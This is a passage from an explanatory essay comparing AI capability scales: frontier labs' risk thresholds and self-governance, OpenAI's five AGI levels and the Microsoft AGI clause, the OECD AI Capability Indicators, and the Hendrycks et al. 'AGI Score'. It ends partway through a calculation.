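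The influences OpenAI acknowledges are smaller and more specific. Before releasing a sufficiently capable model, its staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A footnote says that OpenAI's adoption of these reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". "Parallels" could describe either borrowing or coincidence, though "adoption" suggests borrowing. Another footnote says more clearly that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's five criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The main text mentions neither METR nor biosafety levels. Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2024 that a wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling" had informed its framework. The British government had promoted such policies under that name, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* notes.

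These acknowledgements don't cover some of the similarities. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry concerns a model that helps "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create known threats. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. Both companies have a further threshold for new weapons. Their wording differs in places, and OpenAI, for instance, measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021.

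Neither company credits the other with these thresholds, and the similarity doesn't show that either copied the other. Both consulted specialists in biological weapons, who may well have given them similar advice. The distinction between helping an amateur make a known weapon and helping an expert invent a new one is also fairly obvious once someone asks how AI could make biological attacks worse.

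### A company that sets its own limits

A company has a conflict of interest when it writes its own thresholds, decides when its models have crossed them and can change them later, because delaying a model may cost it a lot of money. SAE's levels have a similar weakness, since carmakers rate their own features, but carmakers at least don't write the definitions.

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its models outpaced its safety measures. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it also said it would not use competitors' equally dangerous models as an excuse to continue. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if others don't. It promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic clearly leads its competitors or if they all have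 strong safety measures. In other situations it may still pause but hasn't promised to.

The threshold for automated research has also moved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The current threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It wanted to detect runaway acceleration, which is a legitimate aim, but it was also changing a threshold that its models were getting close to.

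Anthropic's main defence of the 2026 rewrite is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force, but any developer could use it, and if they all did, none would stop. To limit this, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, to approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors.

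OpenAI has a similar clause. The company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

A second reply is that outsiders can check the companies' work. Anthropic publishes its changes and the reasons for them, commissions a review of its procedures about once a year, and shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Outside experts may also review the substance of a report, but Anthropic has to arrange this only if the Trust asks, or if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. The reviewers can publish criticisms but can't block a release.

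In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside groups, including METR, assess its safeguards from inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR's access may reveal problems that OpenAI would have missed or preferred not to mention. But OpenAI's leadership still makes the decisions and controls the staff who prepare them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI denies.

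Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers a third reply, that good examples spread. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. The spread of these frameworks is some evidence for this, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. This is a costly step for a company to take voluntarily, and Anthropic remains free to reverse it.

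Anthropic largely accepts the objection. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei's essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

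## OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's leaders made a second scale to track the company's progress towards AGI, which its Preparedness Framework doesn't do. The scale has five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organisation, and each level consists of little more than a name and a phrase or two. The newest model OpenAI is known to have rated on this scale is o1, which came out in September 2024.

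### What OpenAI told its staff

OpenAI showed the levels to its employees at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) made them public two days later. Gulf News ran the same Bloomberg story as *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI*. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the meeting and what executives had said there. Executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together and considered them a work in progress. They planned to show the levels to investors and others outside the company, collect feedback, and perhaps make changes.

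Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with short definitions, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed those definitions. The last column of the table gives the fuller descriptions from Bloomberg's story.

| Level | Name | Definition in the document | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
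| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

The document's definitions are easier to meet than the fuller descriptions. A program that reserves a restaurant table takes an action, but it doesn't work for several days. A program that searches old patents for a chemist aids in invention without inventing anything, so it might count as an Innovator under the definition but as a good chatbot under the fuller description. Level 2 also doesn't specify the field of the doctorate, and a physicist and a historian would find different problems basic.

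### Where OpenAI placed its models

At the July meeting, executives said OpenAI was at Level 1 but close to Level 2. They also demonstrated a research project with its GPT-4 model that, in OpenAI's view, showed some new skills approaching human reasoning.

In September OpenAI released o1, a model designed to reason through hard problems. Soon afterwards, at a T-Mobile investor event, Altman presented it as the start of Level 2. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level Three AI* (McKay, 2024) reports that he compared o1 to GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and said that getting from Level 1 to Level 2 had taken a while but that Level 3 would follow quickly.

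Altman was more definite at OpenAI's developer conference that autumn, when the company's product chief asked how close AGI was. In Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), he said the question used to be easy, since a robotic hand that could solve a puzzle cube was impressive but obviously not an AGI. By 2024 it was harder to answer and the term had become "overloaded", so OpenAI was trying to talk about levels instead. He listed the five, adding "roughly", and said that with o1 "we clearly got to level two". He expected Level 3 in the "not distant future" and was a little less certain about AI that speeds up scientific discovery.

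Windows Central reported the same placement in December 2024, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly rated a newer model since. Altman still spoke of "our five levels" in January 2025. In August 2025, when CNBC asked whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, he gave no level. He called AGI "not a super useful term" and said the important thing was the continuing exponential growth in what models can do, according to Newsio's (2025) copy of CNBC's report.

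OpenAI then began to describe its goals with dates and job titles instead of level numbers. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* reported Altman's October 2025 statement that the company was aiming for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. These goals fit his remark at the 2024 conference that an AI better at AI research than all of OpenAI would feel like a new milestone. Such a system would be an Innovator and would also do the work of at least one organisation, so it could be at Levels 4 and 5 at once.

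Two statements from 2026 are easy to mistake for ratings. In June, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described a "third phase" of the company, not Level 3. In September, Altman told Axios (2026) that with GPT-6 Astra "you can start and run a small business effectively". That sounds close to Level 5, but a person still runs the business, and the AI supplies what Altman described as "genius-level employees".

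OpenAI has probably stopped using the levels in public, though it never announced this and may still use them internally.

### Beside Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both rank progress towards general AI in five levels, and both put the ChatGPT of their day on the first. The requirements for the higher levels differ. Google DeepMind ranks systems by how well they perform compared with people, from unskilled people at Level 1 to everyone at Level 5, while OpenAI ranks them mostly by the kind of work they do.

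| Level | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | A system that could reach only one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Emerging AGI | A fluent program whose answers are worse than an unskilled person's is only a Chatbot |
| 2 | Reasoners | Competent AGI | A program that solves science problems like someone with a doctorate, but can't plan a meal or write a decent letter, is only a Reasoner |
| 3 | Agents | Expert AGI | A program that answers almost any question expertly, but never acts, is only an Expert AGI |
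| 4 | Innovators | Virtuoso AGI | A program that invents drugs and does nothing else is only an Innovator |
| 5 | Organizations | Artificial superintelligence | A program that runs an ordinary taxi company is only an Organization |

OpenAI's scale also combines capability and autonomy, which Morris and colleagues rated separately. Level 2 is about how well a system solves problems, while Level 3 is about how long it can work on its own. On Google DeepMind's autonomy scale, "Agent" is the top level, not the third. Its capability scale has six levels, numbered from 0.

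Journalists immediately noticed similarities between scales, but they differed on which scales were alike. Bloomberg's story mentioned Google DeepMind's "five ascending levels" and said "the rankings", which in context most naturally refers to Google DeepMind's, resembled the levels for self-driving cars. Axios compared OpenAI's own ladder with the driving levels and described Google DeepMind's as "another five-level breakdown". *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024), in Fortune, called Google DeepMind's "a very different ladder" and noted that it didn't include doing the work of an organisation. None of the three suggested that OpenAI had copied anyone.

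Axios also said that neither company's levels mentioned AI acting on its own initiative. This is true of Google DeepMind's capability levels, but Axios overlooked the autonomy scale in the same paper. The claim is debatable for OpenAI's levels, which include Agents that act alone for days but on a user's behalf.

In these reports and in Altman's explanations, nobody at OpenAI credits an earlier scale. OpenAI's leaders may well have known about Google DeepMind's scale, since the paper that introduced it had been out for eight months and discussed OpenAI's definition of AGI. But there is no public evidence that they used it. If they did, they took at most the idea of ranking and perhaps the number five, because the names and requirements are different. A missing credit also means less here than it would in a research paper, because people rarely put references on a slide for a staff meeting.

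### Whether they are levels at all

Soon after Bloomberg's story, the AI risk researcher David Manheim published two objections. One was that a scale for "human-level AI" shouldn't include superintelligence, which the upper levels seemed to describe. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, in which a superintelligence greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general kinds of thinking. It might be faster, be much smarter, or combine many smaller minds. Manheim argued that even a Reasoner might qualify because of its speed, that an Innovator might be smarter than people if it had ideas no human had had, and that an Organization sounded like many minds combined. He acknowledged that OpenAI might only mean systems as capable as the people or organisations they replaced.

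The argument is weak for Level 2, because solving basic problems quickly isn't the same as greatly outperforming the best minds. At Level 5, its strength depends on the organisation. No single person could design and build an airliner, so an AI that did an aircraft maker's work would outperform any individual, but an AI that ran a corner shop wouldn't have to. The label "human-level AI" may not have been OpenAI's either. It appeared in the headlines, while Bloomberg's first sentence described the goal as software "capable of outperforming humans". The objection still holds in one respect, because OpenAI never said where on the scale, if anywhere, superintelligence begins.

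Manheim's other, more serious objection was that the five descriptions are different applications of AI, or different paths it might take, and that nothing puts them in this order. Many people can act for someone else without being able to solve problems like a person with a doctorate, and many grocery stores, taxi companies and factories run well without employing anyone who has one. So a future model might be able to run an organisation (Level 5) but not innovate (Level 4), or it might be an Agent without being a Reasoner. Such a model would have no single level, just as the translation program with many languages and the one with high quality could not be ranked against each other. Manheim suspected that the levels were mainly marketing, meant to make OpenAI's progress look predictable.

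Others who discussed the critique expected some levels to arrive together. Chatbots already recall more facts than any person and work much faster. A chatbot that could act alone for days might also be able to coordinate many copies of itself and so do the work of an organisation. Levels 3 and 5 would then arrive at almost the same time, although Level 4 is supposed to come between them.

The levels can reasonably be defended as a forecast rather than a measurement. Altman expected Level 2 to lead quickly to Level 3, presumably because a system that reasons badly will go wrong somewhere in a task that lasts several days. As a forecast, the levels list what OpenAI expected to build, in order, and a model that skipped one would show only that the forecast was wrong. By Altman's account, Reasoners did come before Agents, but this is only one correct prediction, and OpenAI was already working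 on reasoning when it made that prediction.

The best case for the scale is the more modest one Altman gave Bloomberg in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said "you can find people that would call each of those [levels] AGI" and hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding" than asking whether something is AGI. Two engineers who disagree about whether o1 is an AGI could still agree that it solves hard problems but can't work on a project unsupervised for a week. That may be all they need to plan what to build next. Google DeepMind's percentiles are more exact, but they require a test that Morris and colleagues chose not to write. Anyone can give a program a week's work and see roughly how it went. OpenAI also said from the start that it might revise the levels.

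This defence works best for a scale that stays inside the company, but OpenAI planned to show this one to investors, who would want to know whether it was ahead of its rivals. OpenAI was also rating itself. Goldman remarked that being on the verge of Level 2 was convenient, since it suggested that OpenAI was neither lagging behind nor leaping ahead. Axios welcomed the company's attempt to define its terms, but worried that AI companies were only replacing one vague vocabulary with another. The phrase "human-level problem-solving" is indeed not obviously clearer than "AGI".

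Altman's view of progress makes the levels harder to apply. At the developer conference, he described progress as a "smooth exponential" and predicted that people looking back wouldn't agree on when AI had reached AGI. A scale can still divide a smooth curve into levels, but someone has to choose the cutoffs, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any.

### What the word "AGI" was worth

None of the five levels is called AGI. Goldman asked in 2024 whether AGI was Level 5, Level 4, or some Level 6 that OpenAI hadn't mentioned. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but that definition matches none of the levels. An Agent is autonomous but may be worse than people at most jobs, and an Organization might be able to run only one kind of business.

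Microsoft had a financial stake in whether OpenAI had attained AGI. Willison, who traced the history of the clause, found that when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences didn't cover a system that qualified. Because OpenAI had also written the definition of AGI, it could decide when to cut its biggest backer off from its most valuable product.

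The profit condition the companies reportedly added in 2023 made the test more concrete. The figure of about $100 billion was the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. But the condition measured something different from the five levels. A popular enough chatbot might earn $100 billion while still at Level 1, and an AI could do all the work of a charity without earning anything.

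By August 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was reportedly pushing to remove the clause, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). It had also considered walking away from the deal.

The October 2025 agreement gave an independent panel the final decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure service would remain the only cloud service to offer OpenAI's models to software developers. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it were unchanged.

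Two months later they set dates for what was still uncertain. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of progress in AI.

While the clause was in force, the levels let OpenAI report progress without using the term AGI, on which the contract depended. Goldman suspected in 2024 that this was deliberate, writing that nobody could tell how close OpenAI was to AGI and that this "may be exactly the point". No public document shows that the contract shaped the levels, and Altman's stated reason, that people meant too many things by AGI, is plausible on its own. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, suspected a different motive for Altman's retreat from the term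 in 2025, telling Goldman that it was a way to avoid regulation.

OpenAI's leaders used the term "AGI" more freely after the clause ended. At a press briefing for Astra's launch in September 2026, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that "AGI" had become a marketing term.

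## The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

On 3 June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities. The OECD is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy countries. Companies that rate their own models have a stake in the result, but the OECD has no models to sell. It also runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and the team behind the indicators hopes they will eventually lead to "a PISA for AI", according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*.

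The indicators are nine separate scales, each with five levels. They cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; manipulation (handling objects); knowledge, learning and memory; metacognition and critical thinking; and robotic intelligence (combining the other abilities to act independently in the physical world). Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at Level 5 AI can do everything the human ability involves.

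The OECD called this first release a beta version and asked for criticism. The ratings describe AI as of November 2024. The OECD planned to update them in early 2026, but by June of that year it had announced no new ratings on the project's web page.

### Who wrote the scales

The project grew out of a 2016 pilot, in which the OECD used its Survey of Adult Skills to explore what AI could do in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. The team then reviewed existing tests and classifications from psychology and computer science. Job Market Monitor's *AI and the Future of Skills* (2024) describes some of them. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) covers methods, including how to draw out experts' knowledge and whether tests for human workers could measure AI.

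The indicators took five years to develop. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, and a review by another 25 researchers in late 2024. Some reviewers checked the whole framework for gaps, while others examined single scales in their own fields.

These numbers may make agreement on any one scale look broader than it was. Fourteen people wrote the social interaction scale, but Christian Lebiere alone wrote the one for knowledge, learning and memory, and Elena Messina alone wrote the one for manipulation.

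The evidence was uneven too. Ideally, people and AI systems would take the same tests, but many areas have none, so the experts used what evidence they could find and filled the gaps with their own judgement. Vision had some of the best evidence. The vision experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked fairly reliably. Half were at Level 2, many were at Levels 1 and 3, three were at Level 4 and none was at Level 5. They also rated 32 component skills using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. For manipulation, Messina found 11 suitable tests, none of which covered the top two levels comprehensively. The OECD reports no comprehensive test for creativity.

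The main report describes no general procedure for settling disagreements. The robotic intelligence scale draws on workshops and interviews used to build "a consensus view", but some differences between the scales remain. For example, language models often hallucinate, or make things up. The knowledge scale expects AI to overcome this only at Level 5, while the metacognition scale expects AI to evaluate its own knowledge critically at Level 3. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* attributes this difference to differing views of how hard the problem is, and suggests that a later version may reconcile them. It also acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

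### The language scale

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro built the language scale from six dimensions: how well a system handles meaning, which forms of language it can use (such as text and speech), how many languages it covers, what knowledge it has, how well it reasons and how it learns.

| Level | Meaning, knowledge and reasoning | Forms and languages | Learning | Typical task |
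|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords, with no knowledge of the world and no reasoning | Text in one language | Only from rules that people write | Keyword web search |
| 2 | Writes grammatically, knows one body of text, solves basic problems | Two forms, in the languages with the most data | May need retraining or a major redesign to improve | Working out a sentence's grammar |
| 3 | Reliably gets the meaning right, draws on several bodies of text, shows some logic and social reasoning | Most forms and a variety of languages, even with modest amounts of data | Developers improve it in rounds, for example by further training | Scoring essays |
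| 4 | Takes context into account and analyses complex subjects with knowledge on the scale of the web | All forms and a very diverse set of languages, including some with little data | Learns continuously, so that major new versions need no significant redesign | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically and uses up-to-the-minute knowledge | Can pick up any language from a small amount of data | Keeps learning and adapting throughout its life | Describing videos |

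To be rated at a level, a system must consistently and reliably have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level. In November 2024 the experts applied this rule to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It had the knowledge and the range of languages for Level 3, and its developers could improve it with further training. But it sometimes made things up, and it couldn't reliably carry out a well-formed analysis. The experts decided it had most of what Level 3 required and placed it just above the border with Level 2. They also marked it down for being unable to learn as it went along, although this isn't part of the Level 3 description. Apple's assistant Siri was rated Level 2, mainly because it had less knowledge and reasoned worse.

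Another chapter of the same report has a stricter rule, under which AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. By that rule, GPT-4o would have been at Level 2. Google DeepMind's paper has a similar conflict between "most" tasks and "a very high percentage" of them. The OECD might reply that the stricter rule applies to the state of the art as a whole, since the report also says that a particular system may lack some aspects. That reply would work only if another system could do the reasoning that GPT-4o couldn't, and the report doesn't name one.

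### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD rated the best AI in each area, whatever kind of system it was. Large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4o led in only some areas.

| Area | Best AI | Example of a leading system | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Logistics planners that follow explicit rules | 1 |
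| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in chess | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced LLMs | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Not given |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | Not given |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots | Not given |

No single machine had all the abilities in the second column. The nine numbers describe different systems, including a chatbot, a chess program and a factory arm.

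The design of the scales also helps explain why every rating is 2 or 3. Each scale has the steps that AI had already taken at the bottom and those still to come at the top, so the best systems were likely to land near the middle, as the OECD acknowledges. Level 3 in both vision and creativity therefore doesn't mean that AI is equally advanced in the two.

### Nine scales instead of one

The OECD chose a separate scale for each of nine abilities because AI improves at different rates in different areas. It also considered looking at the tasks that make up each job, as is common in labour economics. But the economy has thousands of tasks, most of which mix several abilities, while nine abilities are few enough to explain to government ministers.

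The extra detail is useful for questions about jobs. One of a teacher's tasks is to adapt lessons to pupils' different needs. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* tentatively estimates that this takes Level 5 in language, Level 5 in social interaction and up to Level 4 in problem solving. The best AI of 2024 was at Levels 3, 2 and 2 on these scales. A school could see from this that an AI system would probably have trouble with both understanding the class and preparing the material. A single overall level would have hidden this. However, the OECD warns that the indicators are too broad for judging specific products.

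The drawback is that the scales often can't show which of two systems is more advanced overall. AlphaZero, for example, scored higher than GPT-4o on creativity but lower on language.

The same difficulty arises within individual scales, because most of them combine several dimensions in one number. GPT-4o and the robot AIBO both got Level 2 for social interaction, although GPT-4o had a good memory and no body, while AIBO had a body but could solve only simple social problems. In problem solving, LLMs could handle questions in everyday words, a Level 3 skill, but the kinds of problems they could solve reliably were closer to Level 1. The experts gave them Level 1, largely because of brittleness and hallucination. The same models got Level 3 on the language scale despite hallucinating. The report gives no weights that would explain the difference.

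The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. A system without a body would fail because one of the scales is manipulation, whereas Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind left physical tasks out. Level 5 for creativity requires work as good as that of world-class human creators, and one example is an autobiography that becomes an international bestseller. Almost no human could meet that requirement, but Level 5 for vision requires only ordinary human sight. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and lists this among the problems to fix.

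The OECD (2026) later partly gave up the separation by comparing the nine ratings with the requirements of different occupations. It calculated an "AI Capability Gap" for each occupation, and a smaller gap means that AI comes closer to what the job needs. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative work had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The OECD stresses that this isn't a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, laws and social choices.

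The total's name suggests that it is calculated by subtracting level numbers and adding up the differences. If so, it treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal. A job two levels beyond AI in language would then have the same total gap as a job one level beyond AI in both language and vision.

### What the scales borrow

The creativity scale borrows most clearly from earlier work. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi credit Margaret Boden and Mel Rhodes, two scholars of human creativity. Boden described creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. On the scale, an AI's work is valuable at Level 1, also new at Level 2, and also surprising at Level 3. The knowledge scale draws on the distinction in cognitive science between facts people can state and skills they can only perform. The project's early review also covered hierarchical models of human mental abilities, which are based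 on statistical analysis of people's test scores.

The OECD says less about earlier AI scales. It cites Google DeepMind's levels only to contrast them with its own, calling such definitions abstract and difficult to measure in practice. It describes DeepMind's top level as outperforming all humans "across all tasks", but that level only requires doing so on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The complaint about measurement is fair, but it also applies to the OECD's own upper levels, many of which rest on expert estimates because nobody has written tests for them.

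The main report cites neither SAE's driving levels nor OpenAI's five levels. The OECD says it chose five levels to make progress understandable to people outside the field. Five-level scales are so common that the resemblance is very weak evidence of borrowing.

### Ratings that age faster than the reviews

The most serious criticism of the indicators is that AI companies release better models faster than experts can review them. In the nearly seven months between the final ratings and their publication, OpenAI released o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, both designed to reason through problems step by step. Weak reasoning was one of the main faults the experts had found in LLMs. They had considered a preview of o1, an earlier reasoning model, and judged it still too brittle, but they left the newer models for the next edition.

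The OECD acknowledged when it launched the indicators that "AI moves fast". It planned to update the ratings at the start of 2026, survey a panel of experts every month from that year, and begin developing new tests in 2027. It also opened an online collection to which researchers could submit existing tests. The monthly survey is probably the most useful part of the plan, because experts can say that a rating looks out of date long before they finish rewriting a chapter.

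The OECD also argues that the scales themselves should last, because human abilities hardly change, and that only the ratings need updating. This is convincing for Level 5, which describes what people can do, but the lower levels often describe the technology of a particular period. Level 3 in language, for instance, mentions "fine tuning", a way of training a model further. The order of the levels also reflects what looked difficult in 2024. If AI mastered a Level 5 skill before a Level 3 one, the OECD would have to rewrite the scale itself.

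In November 2025 the OECD followed the beta with the *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), which explains the methods in more detail and responds to early feedback. The report has ten indicators instead of nine because it includes a draft scale for consciousness that the OECD had left out of the beta.

In June 2026 the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project featured the new measure for occupations but no new ratings. The measure is presented as comparing jobs with "current" AI. If it relies on the published ratings, "current" means November 2024, and the measure probably makes many jobs look safer from AI than they were when the paper came out.

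## Two measures of AGI built from human psychology

The OECD wrote a separate scale for each human ability, but two groups of researchers have gone further and used psychology to measure how close AI is to AGI. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues divided general intelligence into ten domains and gave GPT-4 a score of 27 per cent and GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent. Five months later, Burnell and colleagues divided general intelligence into ten faculties, in a paper that builds on Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI.

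The two lists include many of the same abilities but group them differently. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for AI systems without testing a sample of people for comparison. Burnell and colleagues planned a careful comparison with people but published no scores.

### A theory made from test results

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To make this definition testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which psychologists derived from over a century of test results.

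The theory is based on factor analysis, which looks for tests that people tend to do well or badly on together. Suppose a thousand people take a set of short tests. Those who are good at repeating a string of digits may also be good at repeating a string of words, but no better than anyone else at rotating shapes in their heads. The digit and word tests then probably both require an ability that the shape test doesn't.

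CHC theory arranges the resulting abilities in three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list, are at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow the theory, openly or not. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though one of them, Kevin McGrew, helped develop it. They also point readers to its critics.

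The number ten comes from choices Hendrycks and colleagues made, not from the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that they started with one of McGrew's lists, which has 16 broad abilities, and removed six physical or sensory ones. Their own notes on each domain suggest a more complicated process. They left out smell, touch, the sense of movement and physical coordination. They also merged general knowledge with specialist knowledge, combined three kinds of speed into one, and split storing and retrieving long-term memories, a single ability on McGrew's list, into two. This also comes to ten, but someone else could have merged and split the list differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another framework for judging AI, takes only five domains from the same theory.

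### How GPT-5 got 57 per cent

Each domain is worth 10 points, and the total out of 100 is the "AGI Score".

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
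| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what other people believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently and without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
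| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points come from smaller tests. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for theory of mind (working out what others believe), 1 out of 1 for planning and 0 out of 1 for adaptation:

$$2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7.$$

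The smaller tests have their own pass marks. For deduction, a score of 86 per cent on a published set of logic questions, about the human level, earns both points. The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. Its points are split equally between puzzles described in words and the same kind of puzzle in pictures. In each half, a model gets no points below the human median, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 points from the 90th. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning, and the player must make fewer than 15 errors.

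Pass marks make the total score less informative than a percentage usually is. Four points depend on a model making up answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions on a test of facts, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention no partial credit. Cutting the rate from 60 per cent to 6 would apparently earn nothing, but cutting it further to 4 would earn as many points as a model gets for mastering arithmetic and algebra. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent therefore does not help to predict when a model will reach AGI.

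At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues credited GPT-4 with no ability to process images or sound, so it scored zero in both domains and on the parts of the working memory test that use images or sound. Gaining these abilities is real progress, but it isn't what most people imagine when they hear that a model's general intelligence has doubled.

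Hendrycks and colleagues weighted every domain equally because they didn't know which abilities matter most in a machine. They warn that on-the-spot reasoning, which strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, may not do so for AI. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a system score nine points for speed while remembering nothing between sessions, and doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent.

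The choice of weights makes a large difference. If long-term memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score

$$\frac{57}{90} \times 70 \approx 44,$$

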